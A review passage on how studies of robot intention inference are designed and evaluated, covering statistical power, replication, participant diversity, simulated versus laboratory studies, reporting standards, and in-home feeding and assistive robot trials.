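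A study that finds no effect is easier to interpret if the researchers calculated in advance how many participants they needed. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) compared language models that use different methods to reason about what people think. Its researchers calculated that they needed 37 people in one group and 30 in the other, then recruited 50 for each. They found no strong preference for any method, and readers can be fairly confident that a moderate preference would have shown up.

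In studies of intention inference, the number of trials can make a sample look larger than it is. If 12 people do 20 trials each, the study has 240 trials, but trials by the same person resemble one another. If differences between people account for 30% of the variation in the robot's accuracy, the 240 trials give about as much information as one trial each from 36 people.

### Do the results repeat?

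Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, asked whether user studies with robots have the same replication problem as psychology, where one large project replicated only 39 of 100 effects. They compared research practices in the two fields, examined nine meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and collected the few attempts to repeat robot experiments.

In four of the meta-analyses, the median sample sizes were 21, 22, 29 and 37 people, while most of the effects were small or moderate. Some of the original studies left out figures such as averages and variances, and some used questionnaires made for the study without reporting whether they were reliable. Leichtmann and colleagues also found signs that researchers had run many tests without correcting for the number of tests. If a study compares two equally good robots on five independent measures, each with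 a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

The clearest replication failure comes from Ullman and colleagues, who doubted one of their own results because only 42 people had taken part. They repeated the experiment with 140 people and a different robot, with 200 people and the original robot, and with 396 people online. Most of the original results did not reappear in any of the three repeats, and they concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

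A project in Germany, the United States and Mexico was more successful. It tested 47, 51 and 72 people in the three countries, respectively, and confirmed an effect that psychologists had found when two people share a task. It could not properly test a second hypothesis, about how people perceive the robot, because two sites lost data.

Leichtmann and colleagues call their assessment preliminary. The meta-analyses cover topics such as trust, personality and personal space, so they are only indirect evidence about goal inference. Whether a robot identified the right cup is easier to measure than trust. Such results may well be more stable too, but researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

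Human-robot interaction studies are often hard to repeat because laboratories build their own robots and don't share working software. In a 2022 article on reproducibility, Riek, Gunes and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a large robotics conference. Only 16 pointed to code that the checkers could build and run, and the code for 15 of those needed extensive extra work. Riek and colleagues also say that reviewers favour new ideas and positive results, so researchers have little to gain from repeating someone else's study. The main conference on human-robot interaction introduced a reproducibility theme in 2020, partly to change this.

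One advantage of intention inference studies is that another team can repeat a replay test without the robot if the researchers share their recordings and program. The team still needs a robot and new participants to check the study's other results.

### More people or different people?

Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, objects to the emphasis on large samples. Her commentary responds to Hoffman and Zhao's guide to experiments, which includes an example that calls for 64 people per condition. She points out that many workplaces have fewer employees than that, and that units in care homes are small. A laboratory can recruit that many people, but it then needs a reliable robot, assistants and space for a long time, and the volunteers will mostly be people interested in new technology.

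Her more basic objection is that the results of even a large study may not hold for other people, for other tasks or when researchers introduce the robot differently. "I would not prioritize replicability", she writes, because the field doesn't yet understand these influences well enough to predict where a result will hold.

The practical part of this objection is weaker for most experiments on intention inference. The figure of 64 applies when each condition has its own participants. A within-subjects study can detect the same difference of half a standard deviation with about 34 people in total, which is still a large sample for this field but a manageable one.

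Fischer is right that more statistical power does not show whether a result holds for other tasks. Suppose a robot saves people 5 seconds when they reach for cups but slows them down by 5 seconds when they open cupboards. A study of 1,000 people reaching for cups would measure the time saved precisely but miss the delay. With a fixed budget, it may be better to test 34 people on several tasks than 200 people on one.

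Results can also fail to repeat for reasons other than changes in people or tasks. Ullman and colleagues used the original robot and nearly five times as many people in one of their replications, and most of the earlier results still did not repeat. When two small studies disagree, researchers can't tell whether the participants differed or one result was due to chance. Researchers therefore need enough participants to measure an effect before they can work out where it applies.

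There is good evidence that participants come from a narrow range of people. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 827 studies from 17 years of the field's main conference and found that participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations. They also found that reporting of characteristics such as age, disability, body type and technical expertise was limited or unclear.

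The gap between participants and intended users is especially clear in construction. *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction* (Wong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies that measured signals such as brain activity and heart rate while people worked with robots. Most of the 606 participants were students, and 127 (20.9%) reported more than a year of construction experience.

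The choice of participants can directly affect how well a robot infers what a person wants. An experienced worker may reach for a part without hesitating, while a student stops to think. If researchers fit β, which measures how closely people stick to the best action, to the student's movements, the robot will treat the worker's movement as weaker evidence than it is and commit to a goal too late. A robot fitted to people with steady hands would likely be too confident about what someone with a hand tremor wants, because the tremor pushes the joystick in directions unrelated to that person's goal.

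### Testing people through a screen

Online studies can recruit hundreds of people cheaply, so researchers want to know when online results match laboratory results. In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) randomly assigned 29 people to do the same assembly tasks with either a physical robot or a simulated one in a web browser.

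Hümmer and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would place the parts in a similar order. Moving parts with a mouse is faster than moving them by hand, so they used a traffic light to make people wait between parts. They adjusted the waiting times to keep the human's speed relative to the robot the same in both versions.

The same strategies appeared in the laboratory and the simulation. In the second task, 26 of the 29 people built three towers layer by layer, 13 in each group. The groups were less alike in the first task. Seven people in the laboratory and four in the simulation finished the front structure first, while two in the laboratory and six in the simulation alternated between the front and back structures. This difference could be due to chance or to a real effect of the screen. The published counts imply that 16 people used the simulation in the first task and 15 in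 the second, which Hümmer and colleagues do not explain.

People's ratings of safety, workload and how much the robot blocked their view did not differ significantly between the two settings on any of the 14 questions. With about 15 people per group, however, the study had 80% power only for differences of slightly more than one standard deviation. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the settings are equivalent. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the true difference was probably smaller, but they could find no solid basis for setting that limit.

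Their result is encouraging for studies of which part a person will choose next. It provides little evidence about whether a robot can infer that choice from movement, because dragging a part with a mouse doesn't produce the same hand path or glances as reaching for it. Even in the laboratory, an experimenter entered people's actions manually, so the robot didn't have to recognise them.

*VID2REAL HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing a video study around a specific real encounter, with the same place, robot behaviour and questions. In its example, a four-legged robot needs someone to open a door. It waits silently, looks at the person, asks for help aloud, or looks and asks. The researchers filmed all four versions from the person's point of view and showed them to 385 people online. They then had 26 people walk up to the same door, where half met the silent robot and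 half met the one that looked and asked.

When the robot looked and asked, its average social intelligence rating rose from 3.15 to 3.83 out of 5 in the videos and from 3.43 to 3.95 at the real door. Eleven of the 13 people it asked opened the door, compared with one of the 13 who met the silent robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot in both cases.

Viewers' ratings of the videos correctly predicted which robot would get more help, but not how much help the silent one would get. Hauser and colleagues measured willingness to help by asking viewers how well the person in the video represented what they would have done themselves. The silent robot averaged 3.4 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint, yet hardly anyone helped it in person. The online participants were also older, with an average age of 39 compared with 21 at the door, so the use of video may not be the only reason for the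 gap.

Hauser and colleagues used the video results to plan the real study and calculated that 22 people would give 95% power. This appears to be too few. Each viewer rated all four robots, which removes much of the variation between people, but they applied the resulting effect size to a comparison of separate groups, where that variation remains. Based on the spread of the video ratings, the study would have needed about 62 people for that power. With 26, its power was roughly 60%, and the difference in ratings was only just significant. Video studies can be useful for planning if researchers convert the effect size to the design they intend to use.

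Hauser and colleagues expect videos to be less informative when people interact with a robot at length. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), another online study, gives an example of why. If a robot reaches for a stapler when someone wants a water bottle, a person in the room may stop it before it can correct itself. A video viewer has to watch the whole sequence and may rate the robot partly on how well it recovered.

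### Common methods and a sound report

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has helped organise workshops on measuring human-robot interaction. In *Workshop Report*, Bagchi, Marvel and colleagues (2021) describe the second, held online in 2020 with a peak audience of about 35. They consider the lack of consistent test methods and metrics a key barrier to effective teamwork between people and robots. The workshop's goals included common benchmarks, shared datasets in consistent formats and studies that others can reproduce.

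In one talk on predicting human movement, the speaker criticised widely used datasets for errors in the recorded positions and for scenes in which people move in simple, similar ways. A prediction method can score well on such data but be of little use in a crowded room. The speaker proposed recording people in a controlled space with only a loose script, to get accurate positions and varied movement.

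Shared metrics help only if readers also know how researchers obtained the numbers. For a study of intention inference, a sound report would contain at least:

- how the researchers established the person's true goal, and which possible goals they gave the robot
- how they recruited participants, what experience those people had with robots and with the task, and whether any belonged to the research team
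- the main measure, the smallest difference that would matter in practice and the number of people needed to detect it, all chosen before the experiment
- the robot's accuracy for each person as well as overall, along with task times and ratings
- which parts of the system worked by themselves and which relied on an operator
- everyone the researchers excluded, with the reasons, and whether including them changes the result
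- every comparison they made, with the size of the difference and its margin of error
- the recordings and the inference program, where participants have agreed to share their data.

The margin of error is especially important when a study finds no significant difference. In the earlier example, if 12 people save an average of 5 seconds with the new method, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 seconds to a saving of 11.4 seconds. Readers who are told only that the difference was not significant may conclude that the two methods are equally fast, although the new one could well be much faster.

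## Studies in homes and workplaces

Researchers who study intention inference mostly work in limited domains, simplify people's intentions unrealistically and predict only a short way ahead. They can choose laboratory tasks that suit these restrictions, but people at home want things the researchers didn't list in advance, change their minds and stop halfway through a task to talk to someone.

Much of the detailed evidence from homes concerns robots that help people with severe motor impairments. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm that fed six people on a university campus and then one of them at home for five days. Jenamani, Silver and colleagues tested another feeding robot in two people's homes, also over five days (*FEAST*, 2025). Two other teams each placed a wheeled robot with an arm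 in one person's home, for seven days in *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and for 12 days in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026).

| | Laboratory task | Real joint work | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Three objects on a table | 46 types of request from 21 people who need help with eating | Javdani and colleagues; Jenamani and colleagues |
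| Origin of the goal | The experimenter names an object | A user plans to eat while working, then decides that meals deserve his attention | Javdani and colleagues; Nanavati and colleagues |
| People involved | One participant at a time | Caregivers who prepare the food, refill the plate and eat alongside the user | Javdani and colleagues; Nanavati and colleagues |
| Time | Two-hour sessions | Needs that change as a disease progresses | Padmanabha and colleagues; Jenamani and colleagues |
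| Attention | Researchers control the rest of the meal | The user talks, coughs, works or watches television | Nanavati and colleagues |
| Errors | Failures are "inexpensive" | A fork comes too close to the user's eyes | Yang and colleagues; Nanavati and colleagues |

Some laboratory studies have relaxed one of these restrictions, such as by letting people change their goals. Studies in homes relax all of them at once, which makes it hard to tell why something went wrong. In the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explains that the team had worked in the laboratory because evaluating one component requires controlling everything else about the meal.

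The home studies lasted only days, so they can't show what happens when a person's needs change over months.

### Feeding robots outside the laboratory

Nanavati and colleagues' robot asks the user what to pick up by sending a live picture of the plate to the user's phone or tablet. The user taps a piece of food, then picks one of three possible outlines of it. If the user turns the option on, the robot can also infer some smaller things, such as whether there is still food on the fork, and continue without waiting for a tap.

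In the campus study, five participants and one of the team's community researchers, who had helped design the robot, ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The robot picked up the food in 137 of 182 attempts. The median time per bite ranged from 60 to 146 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

Nanavati and colleagues list 47 problems that users resolved themselves and 24 times that a researcher had to step in, for example to move the plate or restart a program. These figures varied widely between people: one participant resolved 8 of 9 problems and another only 2 of 12. Nearly half of the 47 came from one man who kept having to deal with full-screen pop-ups. Since users chose each bite themselves, these counts mostly reflect how well the robot moved and its software ran.

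In the home study, Jonathan Ko, a community researcher with quadriplegia and a co-author of the paper, ate ten meals with the robot, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. The lighting often caused errors in the program that located his face. Once, a caregiver put a cap on his head to stop reflections from his forehead. When such fixes didn't work, Ko steered the fork to his mouth himself, because he didn't want the robot "nearing my eyes" on its own. He found a resting position for the arm from which he could do this with a single button press.

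The robot also had trouble picking up food. Damage to the camera's housing in transit made the fork land off-centre, so food rolled away. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in five of the ten meals, and brought at least 80% to his mouth by itself in six.

Before the study, Ko named five things he wanted to do. He managed to eat while watching television, eat dinner with a caregiver, and feed himself while a caregiver did other work. He could not eat breakfast or a snack while working, because the robot needed his attention and he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing. During the week, he came to think that eating mattered more than finishing his work. The robot failed at two of his five original goals, but those failures mattered less under the goals he had at the end, so its score depends on when researchers ask him what he wants.

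The researchers' presence also affected how Ko ate. He said that if they had not been there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and then taken another, without feeling guilty about making anyone wait. An observer labelling his goal from a video would probably have written that he wanted to finish his meal. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that researchers should eventually stay away.

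Jenamani and colleagues let users describe their preferences in ordinary language. A language model turns each request into changes to the robot's settings, such as its speed or the gesture it waits for. The program checks that the changes are safe, applies them and tells the user what it has done. Interviews with 21 people who need help eating showed why this was necessary. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was near their head, while another had a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck) and had to eat slowly. Settings based on the average user, which worked well for students in the soldier game, would suit neither.

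The robot also infers which bite the user wants next. At the start of a meal, the user tells it what is on the plate and in what order they'd like to eat it. The robot then proposes each bite, taking into account what the user has already eaten, and goes ahead if nobody presses a button within 10 seconds.

Two users, both co-authors, each ate three meals, one while concentrating on the food, one while watching television and one with a companion. Researchers had to intervene 18 times. Seven of the problems were with the hardware and eight were with the web interface, mostly because of a recurring network fault. Two were with the robot's skills, such as picking up food, and only one was with the personal settings.

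The robot did misunderstand its users at times, and these cases reveal more than the count:

- One user leaned forward to drink, and the robot took the movement for a nod that meant the drink was finished. It moved the cup away too soon. The user replaced the nod with a button.
- The same user asked to end each sip by pressing a button. The language model applied this to the fork and the mouth wipe too. The user found out by asking the robot questions and needed several more requests to put it right.
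- The user also wanted more sauce on the potato wedges than on the chicken. The robot had only one setting for how deeply to dip, so the user had to keep changing it between bites.

In the first two cases, the robot misunderstood what the person wanted. In the third, the wish was clear but the robot had no way of storing it, which is the missing-feature problem from the experiments on preferences. Jenamani and colleagues estimate that their system can handle 36 of the 46 types of request from the interviews, and that the robot of Nanavati and colleagues can handle 17.

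An occupational therapist who had not helped develop the system then invented ten scenarios and adjusted the robot for each. The therapist preferred the adjusted robot every time and rated how well it met the requirements at 5 out of 5 on average. The therapist knew exactly what they had wanted, but they also made the requests, could revise them and rated the results. The test therefore mainly shows that someone new to the system could get it to do what they had in mind.

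### Robots that move around the home

Padmanabha and colleagues worked with Henry Evans, who is paralysed and cannot speak but can move his head and click a mouse button. He steered the robot with head movements and could switch on a program that lines up the gripper with an object. The program infers which object he wants from its distance to the gripper:

score = 1 / (1 + 5 × distance)

If the gripper is 0.1 metres from a cup and 0.2 metres from a phone, the cup scores 0.67 and the phone 0.50. The program uses the difference, 0.17, as its confidence, although the scores don't add up to one and so aren't probabilities. It always guesses the nearest object, so if Evans steers past the phone to reach the cup, it will guess the phone for part of the way.

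This rule is crude, but it makes the robot easy to predict, an advantage the diamond game also showed. Evans could wait until the gripper was near the right object before switching the program on, so he deserves part of the credit for its correct guesses. Padmanabha and colleagues had also typed in the names of the objects for each task, so the program never had to identify what in the room he might want. They report that the program reduced his task times and effort while he still felt in control.

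Evans became faster at all the repeated tasks during the week and needed fewer resets. But while he practised, the researchers were also improving the system, and on the third and sixth days they changed the pattern of clicks for switching between controls. His progress is encouraging for potential users, but the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of the changes.

Yang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, avoided this problem by adjusting the system only during the first five of their 12 days and keeping it the same for the other seven. Their user wore sleeves with 128 electrodes on each forearm, which picked up faint muscle signals when he tried to move his paralysed hands. He used these signals to control the robot in 11 tasks, including drinking, opening doors and positioning a tablet to photograph an aquarium.

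The paper reports accuracies of up to 98.0% for recognising "motor intent", which here means identifying which hand gesture a user was trying to make after a prompt. This figure doesn't measure whether the robot knew that he wanted a photograph of the aquarium, which is the kind of goal that intention inference is usually about. When he wanted help lining up the gripper, he named the object aloud in his own words. The earlier system had inferred the object from a list, so letting users name it gave them a much wider choice.

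A single accuracy figure doesn't show how hard it was to keep even gesture recognition working at home. The sleeves shifted and the electrodes' contact with the skin changed, so the researchers had to retrain the program, typically twice a day. A household without a researcher would need someone else to notice the problem and start the retraining.

Only five people used robots at home in these four studies, and three of them were co-authors. Evans had also used the robot from *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) at home. Experienced users give detailed feedback and know how to recover from failures, but they may find the robots easier to use than newcomers would. Jenamani and colleagues make this point about their own results.

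### Robots at work

In factories, researchers want robots to predict which part a worker will pick up next, or when the worker is ready to hand something over. *A Review of Human Intention Recognition Frameworks in Industrial Collaborative Robotics* (2025) lists the remaining problems, including robustness, real-time processing, industrial readiness and the ability to work across different applications.

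One system in the review recognised nine hand gestures with 100% accuracy, and another used a sensor glove to recognise 12 handover gestures with 99.6% accuracy. A third system tried to recognise what people were doing from their ordinary movements as they assembled a gear unit. Its accuracy was 40%, partly because many assembly actions look alike and because parts and hands hid one another from the camera.

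The tasks and sensors differ, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods. But the gap may arise because a worker who makes an agreed gesture, which is close to a command, is trying to be understood, while a worker fitting a bearing isn't trying to tell the robot anything. Both figures are reported as intention recognition, so readers could easily take the 99.6% for gestures as evidence of how well a robot can infer intentions from ordinary work, where the figure was 40%.

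The system with nine gestures also tracked people's gaze, and it cut assembly time by 57.6% compared with pressing keys. That figure compares two ways of giving instructions, so it doesn't measure the benefit of inferring a goal the worker has not expressed. The experiment took place in a virtual environment, without the delays of a physical robot.

Other researchers try to infer a worker's mental state. *Collaborative Robots Adapting Their Behavior Based on Workers' Psychological States* (Morandini, Currò and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 experimental studies, found in a search of 1,089 records, of robots that adapt to workers in this way. Most of the robots respond to cognitive states such as workload, attention and awareness of the situation. They infer these from signals such as heart rate, sweat and gaze, then change their speed or take over part of the job. Only some of the studies deal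 with the movements a worker intends to make, which Morandini and colleagues say are receiving more attention.

A robot can recognise stress correctly without knowing what the worker wants. If her heart rate rises, she may want the robot to slow down, or she may have just lifted a heavy part and want it to carry on. Morandini and colleagues report improvements in fluency, mental workload and performance, but a robot might produce some of these simply by working more slowly. Researchers could check this by comparing the robot that responds to stress with one that slows down equally often but at random.

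On a production line, workers follow the work plan most of the time, so a robot that always predicts the planned step can score well without inferring anything. A trial on a line should therefore report separately how the robot handles departures from the plan, such as a missing screw or a change in the order of work. It should also report how often false alarms held up the worker.

### Asking instead of inferring

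The home studies give good reason to use explicit commands. The robots of Nanavati and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues mainly ask for the target, and the user of Jenamani and colleagues' robot solved the problem with the nod by choosing a button instead. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), 11 older adults gave spoken commands to Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and a language model interpreted their words.

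Being asked didn't seem to tire people much, either. The six people in the campus study had to choose every bite, but five of them scored below 37, the usual average on a common workload scale from 0 to 100. The two home users in the study by Jenamani and colleagues averaged 22 and 7. People may also want to choose. Ko found it empowering to feed himself, even though he thought it would take three times as long.

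Giving commands can take the most effort for the people who most need the robot. In the campus study, people who controlled their phone by voice or with a joystick in the mouth could not do so while chewing or talking, which was one of the main reasons some took longer per bite than others. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with devices that read muscle or brain signals. These signals are noisy and carry little information at a time, so spelling out every step is slow. But the paper also warns that poor inference of what the person wants leads to frustrating conflicts between the person and the machine.

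Whether the robot should ask or guess therefore depends on how long asking takes and what happens if a guess is wrong. Suppose a person needs 5 seconds to choose a bite on the screen, and a wrong bite wastes 70 seconds, which was the median time per bite for two people in the campus study. Guessing saves time only if the robot is wrong less than about 7% of the time (5/70). If she needs 20 seconds to choose because she has to finish chewing first, the limit rises to about 29%. It is higher still if she doesn't much mind which bite comes next. If an error could injure her, the robot should ask even when guessing would save time.

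What a person wants from the robot can change from one meal to the next. One of the people Jenamani and colleagues interviewed wanted the robot to choose more of the bites at social meals. One of the home users thought that writing a full set of requests about general preferences for every new situation would be too much work, and suggested describing the situation so that the robot could propose suitable settings.

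Having a robot propose an action and wait for objections is a compromise that often works well, but a user's silence can mean several things. At the meal with a companion, one user had set the countdown to 100 seconds and still found it distracting, because they had to watch the clock while following the conversation. A user in that position who lets a bite go ahead may want it, or may be listening to their friend.

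### What field measures show

Researchers in homes and workplaces often can't assign goals to people without changing the situation they want to study. They instead measure what they can observe, such as overrides, requests for help, the caregiver's time and whether people keep using the robot. These all matter to users, but none of them alone measures how well the robot infers what a person wants.

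Counting *overrides*, the occasions when a person stops or corrects the robot, can give a misleading measure of how well the robot understands that person. Suppose a robot guesses what the woman from the table example wants 100 times in a month, and she overrides it 12 times. In 4 of these cases the guess was wrong. In 5 it was right, but the arm came too close to her face, and in the other 3 she had changed her mind. She also let 6 wrong guesses pass because a glass would do as well as a cup. The robot was therefore wrong 10 times, which is close to the number of overrides, but only 4 cases appear in both counts. By the next month she has got used to the arm and overrides it only 5 times. This would look like better understanding on a chart of overrides, although the robot is still wrong 10 times.

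*Requests for help* depend heavily on how reliable the equipment is and how well the robot explains itself. Users of Jenamani and colleagues' robot asked researchers 20 questions during their six meals. They could have asked the robot many of these, but they could reach the page for doing so from only one screen. Moving a button might have halved the number of questions to researchers without changing what the robot understood.

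*Caregiver time* shows whether the robot reduces caregivers' work. One of Ko's caregivers did the laundry while he ate, so the robot can free up time during a meal. But researchers, not caregivers, set up the robot and cut the food. If feeding someone takes a caregiver 30 minutes and setting up and cleaning the robot takes 25, the household saves only 5 minutes, even if the robot understands every wish. Ko expected his caregivers to feed him themselves if the set-up took too long, and thought that would be reasonable.

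Continued use is the most convincing sign that a robot is worth having, but people stop using robots for many reasons. Several commercial feeding robots have disappeared from the market. Nanavati and colleagues suspect this happened because the robots' fixed movements led them to drop food or made users strain their necks. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability among the remaining barriers. Someone may also keep using a robot that often misunderstands her if the alternative is waiting for a caregiver. None of the four home studies ran long enough to observe whether people would keep using the robot after the novelty wore off.

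None of the four studies reports as a main finding how often the robot inferred the user's goal correctly, checked against an independent record of what the user wanted. They report success at picking up and delivering food, gesture recognition, task times, interventions and ratings. That is reasonable for robots that mostly ask users what they want, but the studies therefore provide very little evidence about whether the inference methods from the laboratory work at home.

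Robots that ask users what they want could help fill this gap. Each time a user taps the piece of food she wants, a second program could try to predict her choice in the background without acting on it. Researchers would get a labelled choice for each bite of a real meal, without extra effort from the user, and could measure the predictions' accuracy, calibration and log loss as they do with recordings.

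The user's choices would be imperfect labels. Ko's caregivers said they had to pick foods that the robot could handle, so a choice may reflect what the fork can pick up as well as what the user would like to eat. The test would also share the main weakness of a replay test. The predictions would have no effect on the user, so researchers couldn't see how she reacts to a wrong guess. To find out, they could let the robot act on its prediction for a few randomly chosen bites, after she has entered her real choice where the program can't use it. She would have to agree to an occasional unwanted bite, and the researchers would have to limit the test to harmless mistakes.
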